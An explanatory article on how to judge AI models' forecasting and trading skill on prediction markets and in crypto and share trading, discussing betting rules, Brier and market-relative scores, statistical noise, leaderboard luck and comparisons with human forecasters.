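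Win rates were an even poorer guide to profit there. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but had a return of -1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and had a return of -0.09%. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades, so it must have won either five of seven settled positions or ten of fourteen.

Four newer models joined on 6 March with simulated money. In three days, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%, while GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on Kalshi from five trades. Their simulated orders always went through, which real orders don't always do. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary market movements could explain differences of about 5% over such a short period, so we can learn almost nothing about the models from these results.

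### Turning stated forecasts into bets

Prophet Arena, a benchmark led by researchers at the University of Chicago, removes most of these decisions. Its models state probabilities, and a fixed rule turns them into simulated bets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 Kalshi events that ended before 11 October 2025, three-quarters of them in sport. Every model received the same news and market prices.

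Under this rule, a bettor puts $1 on every contract, buying Yes if the model's forecast is above the price and No if it is below. The stake is the same whether the difference is one percentage point or fifty. The return is the average amount paid back per dollar bet, so the bettor breaks even at $1.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Paid back per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
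| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score and the best return of the five models, but it still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. Grok 4 had the second-best Brier score but the fourth-best return. The margins of error on the returns range from 4 to 10 cents, so chance could explain much of this order.

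When the market price is itself used as the forecast, neither side of a bet looks better. The rule as written is to buy Yes in that case, so the market price's return of about 90 cents is roughly what a bettor would have got by buying Yes on everything. GPT-5's 94 cents looks better compared with that return than with a dollar.

The comparison also depends on when a model makes its forecast. When events were still far off, several models had better Brier scores than the market price. Near the end, traders reacted faster to news, and the price became more accurate than the models. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts from the last three hours.

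Earlier in 2025, the two measures had ranked different models first. eWeek's *Can AI Predict the Future?* reported that GPT-5 led the leaderboard on accuracy, while o3-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, made more money. In its best-known profitable bet, o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning a football match when the market price was 11 cents, according to the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times its stake.

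eWeek wrote that o3-mini had "bet big", but the stake was the same as on every other event. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, explains the rule that Prophet Arena used at the time. It put $1 on each event, all of it on the outcome with the highest ratio of forecast to price. This favours outsiders. Suppose three outcomes cost 70, 25 and 5 cents, and a model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The ratios are 0.86, 1.2 and 2, so the whole dollar goes on the 5-cent outcome, although the model gives it a 90% chance of losing. If it wins, the bet pays $20.

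One such win can change the rankings on a leaderboard. Over 100 events, a single ninefold payout adds 9 cents to the average return, more than the difference between GPT-5 and Grok 4 in the table.

Li also offers a version of the rule for a more cautious bettor, who divides the dollar in proportion to the forecasts, as Kelly's gambler does. In the example, that bettor puts 60, 30 and 10 cents on the three outcomes. If the favourite wins, the cautious bettor gets back 86 cents and the other bettor gets nothing. If the outsider wins, the cautious bettor gets $2 and the other gets $20. Both use the same forecasts, so the entire difference comes from the betting rule.

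Rankings by profit and by Brier score can also differ because market prices are more accurate in some subjects than in others. Li illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A is much better at forecasting sport, and model B is slightly better at finance. Model A has the better Brier score overall, but model B makes more money because market prices are good in sport and poor in finance. If sports prices are exactly right, every bet on them breaks even on average before costs, so B's bad sports forecasts worsen its score without costing it money, and A's good ones earn nothing.

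### One model, two trading systems

Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% on Kalshi in *Prediction Arena*. A few weeks later, it made money on the same exchange in the live trial by Gu and colleagues. Their account grew from $200 to $360.67 over 26 days in April and May 2026, a gain of 80% after $26.31 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

In this trial, the model supplied only probabilities. A program bet in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, and adjusted the positions every two hours as either changed. Gu and colleagues avoided contracts on whether someone would say a particular phrase, because models had forecast these badly in earlier tests. *Prediction Arena*, by contrast, included two series (of 29) about what Donald Trump would say. Gu and colleagues also traded only in markets due to close in 2 to 14 days, which probably ruled out the daily temperature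 contracts on which Gemini had done so poorly.

The trials also differed in date, search tools and amount of money, so the results don't show how much each choice contributed. Even with $200, the program filled only 236 of its 396 orders. Gu and colleagues wanted to test whether their betting rule would work despite spreads, fees and missing sellers, and they say the trial was too small to establish a reliable profit.

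The effect of betting rules is easier to isolate when the forecasts stay fixed and only the trading changes. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) does this with replayed market data and finds that rules for selecting markets, sizing bets and limiting risk improved the results considerably. The sample was modest, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

A forecaster can also appear to trade better because it trades less. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays Kalshi order books from four events, including a professional football game and a day's high temperature in New York. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost 2.77% of its money, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. But the model bought 2,077 contracts and the random program bought 83. Per contract, the random program lost slightly more, about 6 cents compared with the model's 5.

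A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67% in the same test. A single bitcoin market accounted for $64.10 of its $66.68 profit.

### Shares and cryptocurrency

Share and crypto prices don't settle at 0 or 1, so the size of each move matters as much as its direction. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict whether bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer none, so the model learned only the direction of moves. The trained model classified days more accurately than the original, but earned a lower return in simulated trading.

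A 1% move and a 12% move counted equally in the reward. A trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 12% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses almost 4% overall. Accuracy is not a strictly proper score, so this result does not show that a better Brier or log score would also have come with a worse return.

Alpha Arena is the best-known crypto trading contest between AI models. Its first season ended on 3 November 2025. According to Cointelegraph's *China’s budget AI bots smash ChatGPT in crypto trading face-off*, Qwen3 Max won with a profit of $751, or 7.5%, and was the only model to make money, while ChatGPT lost 57%. ForkLog reported only that more than half of the models lost money.

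Cointelegraph traced Qwen's profit to a bet on bitcoin with 20-fold leverage, so each 1% rise in the price gained 20% of the money behind the bet. If Qwen had put its whole account behind the bet, a rise of less than 0.4% would have produced the winning margin, and a fall of 5% would have wiped the account out. One such bet is better evidence of how much risk a model takes than of how well it forecasts bitcoin.

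The models also had different trading styles in a later season. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini sometimes bet on falling prices and Qwen readily used high leverage. In a rising market, a model that habitually buys will do well regardless of its forecasting skill.

Fund managers deal with this problem by splitting a return into beta, the part that comes from exposure to the whole market, and alpha, the rest. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents trading shares. None of its runs had an alpha distinguishable from chance, and a simple rule that followed price trends made more money than every agent. The agents bought shares in the companies with the best news, but only after prices had moved.

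Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested whether AI models could profit when prices might not yet fully reflect the news. Five models traded before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 sharp price falls on bad news. Before earnings announcements, the models mostly bought, and they earned about as much as a trader who bought every time. After the falls, they did no better than a trader who bought every time. The only gains came from events that the models had memorised in training.

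ThinkAdvisor reported that in a benchmark from the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. But a trader can make money from a correct prediction only if other investors expect something different.

To separate timing from exposure, Yupeng Zhang (2026) compared how a share performed while an agent held it with how it performed while the agent stayed out, adjusting for how much of the time the agent was invested. The agents tended to hold shares at the wrong moments. Shuffling the order of an agent's decisions removed much of this effect, so the losses came from when the agents traded and not just from how often.

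The largest of these tests with real money used only one model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All of them ran Qwen3-235B, but the users' settings and written strategies varied. The agents showed no ability to predict the direction of prices, and a successor group lost money. Ranking these accounts by profit would have compared users' instructions and luck rather than models.

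### What the crowd does not know

Profit depends on much besides forecasting skill, but Zhang and colleagues defend it as a harder test than a score because a model cannot make money by agreeing with the crowd. They argue that a purchase at 99 cents shows almost nothing, while a model that buys at 20 cents and turns out to be right has shown knowledge that the market price did not reflect.

The Prophet Arena results support part of this argument. A program that copied the market price would have had a Brier score of 0.187, better than four of the five models in the table, without adding any information. Its forecasts would have given no reason to bet. A market-relative score also avoids rewarding copying, since a copied price scores zero, but making a profit also requires finding a seller and paying trading costs.

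The argument requires many bets. If prices are correct, one in five 20-cent contracts pays off no matter who buys them, so a single success is weak evidence of skill.

The reasons behind a trade can provide evidence that the profit alone cannot. In April 2026, Kalshi traders were betting on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. Yes cost 77 cents, and Gemini 3's forecast was about 77%. The model then identified an order in the news as dating from 18 April, one day too early to count, and lowered its forecast to 31%. Yes cost 66 cents at that point, and Gu and colleagues' program bought No. The president signed no executive orders that week, and the trades made $19.23.

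Another live trade depended on the timing of official data. The US government had announced a large release from its emergency oil reserve, and traders expected the next report to show less than 415 million barrels. Gemini 3 initially forecast the same, but then took into account that the report measured stocks at 7 a.m. on Friday and that the government had awarded the first oil contracts only that day. The program bet against the traders' expectation, buying 81 market contracts at 12 cents each. When the report showed 415.44 million barrels, the price rose to 87 cents and the program sold its contracts for a gain of $60.75. Losses on its earlier bets reduced the total gain to $45.65.

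In both cases, the model had found a specific, checkable mistake in the reasoning behind the market price. Gu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how the system worked, so they do not show how often it found such mistakes. The amounts were also tiny, with about $11 at risk in the oil trades.

Some apparent pricing mistakes may be impossible to exploit. In January 2026, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance to more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month, while the market priced Yes at 98 cents. The same market put a higher price on more than three inches, even though any month with that much rain also has more than two. Less than two inches fell, and a simulated purchase of No at 5 cents returned 1,900%. Gu and colleagues suggest that thin trading or slow updates caused the inconsistent prices. A real trader might have found few contracts on offer at 5 cents.

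### The claim of $35 to $2 million

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports claims of far larger profits. At a conference on prediction markets, the founder of the startup Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling prices, and to have similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket.

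Preseen's claim amounts to a 57,000-fold gain, or one doubling about every two weeks. A small advantage over the market could produce such a gain if repeated across thousands of bets. Under Kelly betting, the AI would need a total log score about 11 points better than the market's. Alexander says that AIs can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and 200 a week for 30 weeks makes 6,000 bets. If every price were 50% and every true probability 53%, correct forecasts would beat the market's log score by an average of 0.0018 per bet, or about 11 in total. This calculation ignores trading costs and assumes that the bets come one after another and that each market can absorb ever larger stakes.

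FutureSearch's figure is harder to interpret. A fund could beat the stock market by 25% by gaining only 15% while shares fell 10%. Alexander does not give the period or the amount invested.

He believes both companies, though he concedes that FutureSearch may have been lucky in the stock market. His essay includes no trading records for either. The public evidence it cites for Preseen is the company's results in Metaculus forecasting contests. Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, won a finance tournament and was around 40th partway through the summer Cup. These results make it more plausible that the bot can forecast well, but they cannot confirm a balance on Kalshi.

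Alexander explains how an AI could make these profits without forecasting better than the best people. A person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out a bet, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can repeat the process across hundreds of markets. Preseen's founder told him that it could not multiply its money like this again, because its AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and others with similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

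## How much evidence separates skill from luck?

If Preseen did turn $35 into $2 million, luck is an unlikely explanation. When every price equals the true probability, no way of betting changes a trader's expected wealth, so a crowd of traders who start with $1 each will still have $1 each on average. If none of them can go into debt, at most one in 57,000 can be expected to multiply their money 57,000-fold. By the same reasoning, luck has up to a 55% chance of producing an 80% gain like the one in the live trial by Gu and colleagues. For example, a trader who puts all their money on one fairly priced 55-cent contract has a 55% chance of gaining about 80%.

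This limit holds for any betting strategy, but it uses only the final balance. A record of separate forecasts or bets contains more evidence, and how much more depends on the size of the forecaster's advantage relative to the noise in each result.

### Noise in the market-relative score

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate this noise for the market-relative Brier score. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score on one question is

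(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² + 2(p − b)x.

Only x is uncertain, and its variance is q(1 − q). The formula multiplies x by 2(p − b), so

variance = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

Suppose the price is 0.60 and the forecast is 0.80, which is the true probability. The expected market-relative score is +0.04, and its standard deviation on one question is 0.16, four times as large. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n, so it takes 16 such questions just to make it equal to the expected score.

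A convincing test needs more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov allow a 5% chance of crediting a model that is no better than the market, and want an 80% chance of recognising one that is better. The expected average must then be 2.49 standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the average. This gives

n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / (expected score)².

The table shows the result for events with a probability near 50% and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 percentage points. The last column gives the edge (the gap between the true probability and the price) needed to produce each average score.

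| Average market-relative score | Questions needed | Edge required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 9 points |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 11 points |
| 0.02 | 348 | 14 points |
| 0.03 | 155 | 18 points |
| 0.05 | 56 | 24 points |

The smaller samples are enough only for unusual forecasters. A model whose 15-point disagreements are exactly right has an expected score of 0.15² = 0.0225, so the often-quoted 350 questions apply to a nearly perfect forecaster. To average 0.05, a model's disagreements would have to be in the right direction but far too small. A model with three-quarters of its disagreement justified averages about 0.011 and needs 1,100 questions.

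Scoring only questions on which the model disagrees substantially with the price would increase the standard error, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's own formula, although they suggest it as a way to reduce that error. Large disagreements are more informative, because the expected score grows with the square of the disagreement while the noise grows only in proportion to it. If the same share of every disagreement is justified, one 30-point disagreement gives as much evidence as four of 15 points or 36 of 5 points. But dropping the small disagreements from a finished record only loses a little evidence.

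The variance formula also works for comparing two forecasters, with the second one's forecast in place of the price. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives a rule of thumb from it. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. When every event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who always says 60% has a 16% chance of getting a better score than one who always says 50% over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

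MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. His margin over 64 matches was 0.002, and the runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the winner "had probably got lucky".

### A simulated contest with known skill

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to run Foresight Arena for 50 rounds of about seven questions, or 350 questions per model. They have not yet published live results, but they simulated a contest of that size. They named the five simulated forecasters after real models but did not test those models, so the table uses letters instead. Three forecasters worked from the true probabilities, and two added random errors to the market price. The last column is the average score divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 usually count as statistically significant.

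| Simulated forecaster | Worked from | Market-relative score | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True probability | +0.0049 | 0.0036 | 1.37 |
| B | True probability | +0.0041 | 0.0037 | 1.10 |
| C | True probability | +0.0034 | 0.0035 | 0.99 |
| D | Market price | −0.0015 | 0.0017 | −0.86 |
| E | Market price | −0.0077 | 0.0038 | −2.03 |
| Random guesser | Nothing | −0.1390 | 0.0192 | −7.24 |

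None of the five was significantly better than the market, although three of them had access to the truth. The best one beat the price in only 56% of rounds. The contest did expose the random guesser, whose score was about seven standard errors below zero. (The paper's text says 40, which doesn't match its own table.)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming differences this small would take between 2,200 and 15,500 questions. They assume 15-point disagreements with the price, but the standard errors in the simulation imply disagreements about half as large, and therefore less noise. If the measured scores of A and C are their true averages, A would need about 1,150 questions and C about 2,200. Even 1,150 is more than three times the number of questions in the planned contest.

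### Is profit noisier than a score?

With equal bets, profit can be less noisy than a score, though people often object to profit as a grade because it is noisier. Suppose every contract costs 50 cents, every event has a 55% chance, and the model forecasts 55% and buys one contract on each question. Its profit and its Brier score then both depend only on how many events happen.

The model makes a profit if more than 50% of the events happen, but it beats the price on the Brier score only if more than 52.5% do. The expected share is 55%, which is 5 points above the first threshold and 2.5 points above the second. Halving the margin quadruples the sample needed, so the same test as before requires about 610 questions to show that the bets are profitable and about 2,450 to show that the forecasts are more accurate than the price.

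Profit takes fewer questions to establish because it requires only some of the model's disagreement with the price to be justified, while beating the price on the Brier score requires more than half of it to be justified. The log score has almost the same threshold in this example, and showing an advantage on it takes about 2,460 questions. A Kelly bettor's money grows with the log score, so showing growth takes just as many.

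The archived forecasts that Gu and colleagues tested show the same pattern. The table lists the five entries that scored better than the market, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Entry | Market-relative Brier score | Return from Brier betting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 (0.0014 to 0.0136) | 38.9% (27.4 to 50.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 (0.0016 to 0.0063) | 27.9% (21.1 to 34.3) |
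| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 (0.0008 to 0.0073) | 29.0% (16.7 to 42.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 (0.0003 to 0.0067) | 26.7% (14.4 to 41.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 (0.0002 to 0.0057) | 25.9% (13.4 to 38.9) |

All the intervals exclude zero, but some of the score intervals do so only narrowly. The scores are two to three standard errors above zero, while the returns are roughly four to eight standard errors above it. So the evidence that these forecasts contained information missing from the price is much stronger than the evidence that they were more accurate than the price.

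### Why real trading records are noisier

The 50-cent example has equal stakes, independent outcomes and no long shots. Real trading records seldom have any of these features.

When a model's stakes vary but don't follow its edge, its record provides less evidence of skill because the result depends mostly on the largest bets. Suppose a model makes 90 bets of $1 and ten of $30, all at 50 cents and with the same edge. Those 100 bets provide only as much evidence as about 17 equal bets, which is the square of the total stake divided by the sum of the squared stakes (390²/9,090). But a model that bets more where its edge really is larger can provide more evidence than one that bets the same amount each time.

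Compounding magnifies small differences in luck. In the 50-cent example, a Kelly bettor stakes 10% of its money each time. After 100 bets, the expected 55 wins turn $100 into $165. It would have $450 with 60 wins and $61 with 50. Its chance of finishing with a loss is 31%, compared with 13% for a model that bets a fixed $1 on the same questions.

With real forecasts, the uncertainty can be very large. Gu and colleagues estimated how much better Brier betting did than Kelly betting for Claude Fable 5, and their 95% interval runs from −1.3 billion to +142 percentage points. The Kelly bettor lost everything in some of their resampled histories and gained more than a billion percent in others. Their version of Kelly betting allows borrowing, which makes the results more extreme.

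Correlated bets provide less evidence than the same number of independent bets. If each pair of n equal bets has a correlation of ρ, together they provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent bets. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 bets provide about as much evidence as nine independent bets, and no number of bets can provide more than ten would.

The 2024 US presidential election produced this effect among human traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares traders by zip code. Where less than 40% of voters chose the Republican candidate, 33.7% of traders finished with a profit. Where the Republican share was above 60%, 50.6% of traders did. Traders in Republican areas had bought more contracts on Donald Trump, who won, so their higher success rate doesn't show that they were better forecasters. Profits followed the swing towards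 Trump since 2020, not how Republican an area had long been, and buyers of Trump contracts lived in the places with the largest swings.

Correlation between questions also affects scores. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts 2025 political and economic events in September 2024. If it treats one election result as certain, it has roughly an even chance of being right about many questions at once. When many models with different biases compete, the top scorer may well be an overconfident model that guessed correctly.

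Profit per dollar bet varies most on long shots. A dollar bet on a fairly priced 50-cent contract has a standard deviation of $1, compared with $4.36 for a 5-cent contract. If a model's bets earn 10% on average, demonstrating that edge takes about 610 bets at 50 cents and about 12,900 at 5 cents.

A few wins can therefore determine the whole return. Gu and colleagues report that when forecasts from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the market's by 70 to 90 points, the models were right only 10.5% of the time, yet the bets returned 198%. These bets made up less than half a percent of the total, so only a handful of wins produced this return.

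### Twenty gamblers on a leaderboard

A leaderboard adds another source of luck, because readers look first at the top model. Suppose 20 models each put all their money on a different 5-cent contract, the prices are fair, and the outcomes are independent. Each model has a 95% chance of losing everything, but there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one ends up with 20 times its money. If the contracts are instead the 20 possible outcomes of a single event, one model is certain to end up with 20 times its money.

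The Kelly bettor that turns $100 into $165 in a typical run of 100 bets is skilled, but it has less than a 1% chance of finishing with a twentyfold gain. If it joined the contest, a gambler would usually finish ahead of it. The winning gambler would still have a 5% chance of repeating the twentyfold gain.

A Brier leaderboard limits how much any one question can matter. Over 350 questions, a single outcome can change a model's average market-relative score by at most 2/350, or about 0.006. Luck still inflates the top model's score. Suppose 20 models are exactly as accurate as the market, differ from its forecast by 15 percentage points on each question, and make independent errors. After 350 questions, the top scorer will beat the market by about 0.015 on average. Real models tend to make similar errors, which makes the effect smaller.

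### An 80% gain in 26 days

A short trading record is hard to interpret, as the live trial by Gu and colleagues shows. A program trading on Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts turned $200 into $361. The model made 1,605 forecasts, and the program traded in 129 markets with a win rate of 50.9%. The account's largest drop from a peak was $31.47.

Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. If that is also a percentage of the original $200, those six trades produced about $112 of the $161 profit. A return that depends so heavily on a few trades could easily have been much lower.

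Gu and colleagues also divide the return into 72 points from the score gap and 8 from divergence. If a model's forecasts are exactly right, these two parts are equal on average. In this trial, prices and outcomes moved in the model's favour by far more than its forecasts implied. The forecasts may have been too cautious, but good luck could also explain the difference. Gu and colleagues weighted this breakdown by profit, which may exaggerate the imbalance.

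Trimming, or removing the best and worst bets, is a useful check on whether a few trades dominate, but a trimmed return can mislead when wins and losses differ in size. Suppose a skilled trader makes 40 bets of $1 each, buying contracts at 5 cents that have a 10% chance of paying $1. Typically, four bets win and pay $20 each, for a total profit of $40. Removing the three best and three worst bets leaves one win among 34 bets, a loss of $14.

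The opposite happens with near-certainties. A trader who buys 60 fairly priced contracts at 95 cents breaks even if three of them fail. Removing the three failures and three of the successes leaves 54 wins and no losses, so a trader with no skill appears to profit.

Paleka and colleagues point to another remedy from finance, adjusting returns for risk. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Analysts normally subtract the return on a safe investment first and convert the ratio to an annual scale. The live trial's ratio was 3.35, which would be exceptional if a fund sustained it for years.

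A Sharpe ratio means much less over 26 days. An account that stays flat for 25 days and gains g on the other has an average daily return of g/26 and a standard deviation of g/√26. The ratio is 1/√26, or 0.196, and multiplying by √365 annualizes it to 3.75. A single lucky day of any size therefore produces a higher Sharpe ratio than the trial did.

Gu and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 0.90 to 6.12 for their Sharpe ratio. A standard approximation for independent daily returns gives a much wider interval, from about −2.8 to 9.5, which includes zero. Under the test used for scores, the number of years needed to show that a trader's average return is above zero is 6.18 divided by the square of the true Sharpe ratio. That is about 200 days for a ratio of 3.35 and more than six years for a ratio of 1.

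The Sharpe ratio can also hide risk. A model that buys 100 fairly priced 99-cent contracts, one after another, has a 37% chance of winning every time. Its returns would then all be equal, so their standard deviation would be zero and its Sharpe ratio would be infinite, even though a single loss would have wiped out its gains.

### Equal stakes and resampling by event

Betting the same amount on every question prevents one large bet from dominating the result, but organisers must choose whether to equalise dollars or contracts. A dollar buys two contracts at 50 cents or twenty at 5 cents, so equal dollar stakes still give long shots a large influence. Buying one contract per question reduces that influence.

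The choice of weights can turn a loss into a gain. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines purchases of long shots on Polymarket. These lost money on average, both when every market had equal weight and when every dollar did. They made money when related contracts were grouped into events and every event had equal weight. An organiser who picks the weights after seeing the results could therefore report either a loss or a gain. Equal stakes also leave out how strongly a model disagrees with the price, which is useful information if its larger disagreements come with larger edges.

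To account for correlated bets, Gu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the return with a bootstrap. They draw events at random from the record, keeping all the bets on each event together and allowing repeats, until they have as many events as they started with. They calculate the return for this new history, repeat the process many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

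The archive contains many forecasts of the same event, so resampling its 94,453 forecasts one at a time would treat them as independent evidence and make the intervals too narrow. Resampling by event keeps those forecasts together, but it still misses correlation between events, such as several political questions that depend on one election. It also cannot add an outcome that never occurred. If a model has bought only 99-cent contracts and won every time, every resampled history will contain only wins.

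*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a related test that Gómez-Cram and colleagues use on Polymarket accounts. The test compares an account's profit with what the account would have made if a coin toss had decided which side to take. One toss applies to all the account's trades on an event, so buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" does not count as two successes. The test keeps the account's own choice of events. It can show that a trader was skilled at picking sides across those markets, but not which markets the skill was in.

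### Testing again on new events

Luck should not carry over from one period to the next, so a second period can help show whether a trader is skilled. Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts as skilled on one set of events and then checked them on others. Of the accounts first classified as skilled, 44% kept the classification, compared with roughly 10% of skilled fund managers in published studies of mutual funds.

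*Whether Is Not When* (2026) runs a similar check on profits from betting on when an event will happen. It covers 13,241 Polymarket accounts that made such bets in at least five groups of related contracts. If none of the accounts had any skill, about 5% of them (660) would still pass a test at the 5% level, but 7.8% (about 1,030) passed. The paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% of all the accounts had skill, which means many of the accounts that passed were lucky.

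Of the accounts the researchers selected for significant results in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% were significant again in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others. Past success did identify better traders on average, but most of the selected accounts failed to repeat it. The researchers estimate that almost no account had real skill at profiting from bets on whether an event would happen at all.

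For AI models, the forecasts for the two periods must be made on different dates. Paleka and colleagues point out that changing when questions settle is not enough. If a model makes all its forecasts in September 2024, one guess about the election can affect its results in both early and late 2025. If it makes one set before the election and the other after, the election is uncertain in only one of the periods. However, two live periods take twice as long as one, and developers may have replaced the model before the second ends.

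### Correcting for the number of entrants

When 20 models with no advantage each take an independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, the same as for the 20 gamblers. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of entrants, so each of the 20 models has to pass at the 0.25% level. This roughly doubles the number of questions needed, from about 350 to 750 for an average market-relative score of 0.02, and from about 1,400 to 3,000 for a score of 0.01.

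After the correction is applied to the 18 entries in the archive of Gu and colleagues, only Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) is still significantly more accurate than the market, but all five returns in the table above remain significant. GPT-5.5 (B) made money despite scoring worse than the market, but its return is significant only without the correction for the other 17 entries.

The correction is too strict when entrants are similar, such as different prompts for the same model, because they do not have 18 independent chances to be lucky. It also leaves the winner's score or return exaggerated, and only new data can fix that.

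Applying the correction also requires knowing the number of entrants, which public claims rarely include. A company may test many trading programs and announce only the best. If prices are fair and one attempt has a 55% chance of an 80% gain, two independent attempts have an 80% chance of at least one such gain. It would take far more hidden failures to explain Preseen's claimed profit by luck. Even among 1,000 companies betting at fair prices, the chance that any of them would multiply its money 57,000-fold is less than 2%.

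## What does a rank against human forecasters measure, and what does it reward?

A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, so organisers compare forecasters on the same questions. They can use a market price as the comparison, but many questions have no market, and few people can judge how impressive a market-relative score of 0.01 is. A claim that a system forecasts as well as the best people is easier to understand, but its meaning depends on who those people were and how the organisers compared them with the system.

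### The peer score

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If forecaster i gave a probability pᵢ to what happened, then

peer score = 100 × (ln pᵢ − average of ln pⱼ over all other forecasters j).

Suppose three people forecast the same event:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it does not |
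|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| Ben | 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| Cleo | 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

If the event happens, Ana's log score is −0.22 and the other two average −0.71, which puts her 49 points ahead. These relative scores always add up to zero on a question, so one forecaster can gain only if others lose. Ben's relative score is positive whether or not the event happens, because a bold forecast loses more log score when it is wrong than it gains when it is right.

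Like the market-relative score, the peer score is proper, because Ana's forecast doesn't affect the other people's log scores. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* sets payments the same way, with each forecaster receiving their own score minus the average score of all the others.

But Ana's peer score does depend on how well the others forecast. If Ben and Cleo improve, her score falls even though her forecasts are as good as before. So an average of +18 among bots is not the same achievement as +18 among the people on the main Metaculus site.

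A forecaster's rank in a tournament depends on the sum of its peer scores, with zero for every question it skipped. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a spring 2026 tournament for AI bots in which Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points on 228 questions and finished fifth. manticAI averaged 16.0 but answered 293 questions and finished fourth. A bot from FutureSearch had an average good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Metaculus uses sums because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. The rule also favours entrants that can answer every question, which is easier for a program than for a person with limited time.

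### The average person, the best people and the crowd

A high rank can mean that a system forecasts better than the average participant, the best people, or the crowd's combined forecast. A system can easily beat one of these without beating the others.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports how Metaculus's own bots, fairly simple programs built around a single model, did in three seasons of the Metaculus Cup. The last column counts only people who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

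| Season | Rank among all entrants | Rank among regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bots moved from the top 7% to the top 3% of all entrants. But compared with the regulars, they finished in the lower half every time and did worse in spring than in autumn. Most entrants forecast on too few questions to build up a high total, so a bot can outrank them largely by answering more questions.

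The crowd's combined forecast is harder to beat than most of the people who contribute to it, because their individual errors partly cancel. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, called the Community Prediction. It averages a peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A bot could therefore beat 90% of forecasters and still be less accurate than their median forecast.

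"The best people" can also mean either the winner of a contest or people an organiser picked beforehand for their past results. The winner of a large contest was probably both skilled and lucky. The people picked beforehand make a fairer standard because their selection doesn't depend on luck in the current contest.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

In the most recent comparison, the summer 2026 tournament, Wilson compared ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters, who were picked beforehand, with a team of the ten best bots from a field of 274. The result was a statistical tie.

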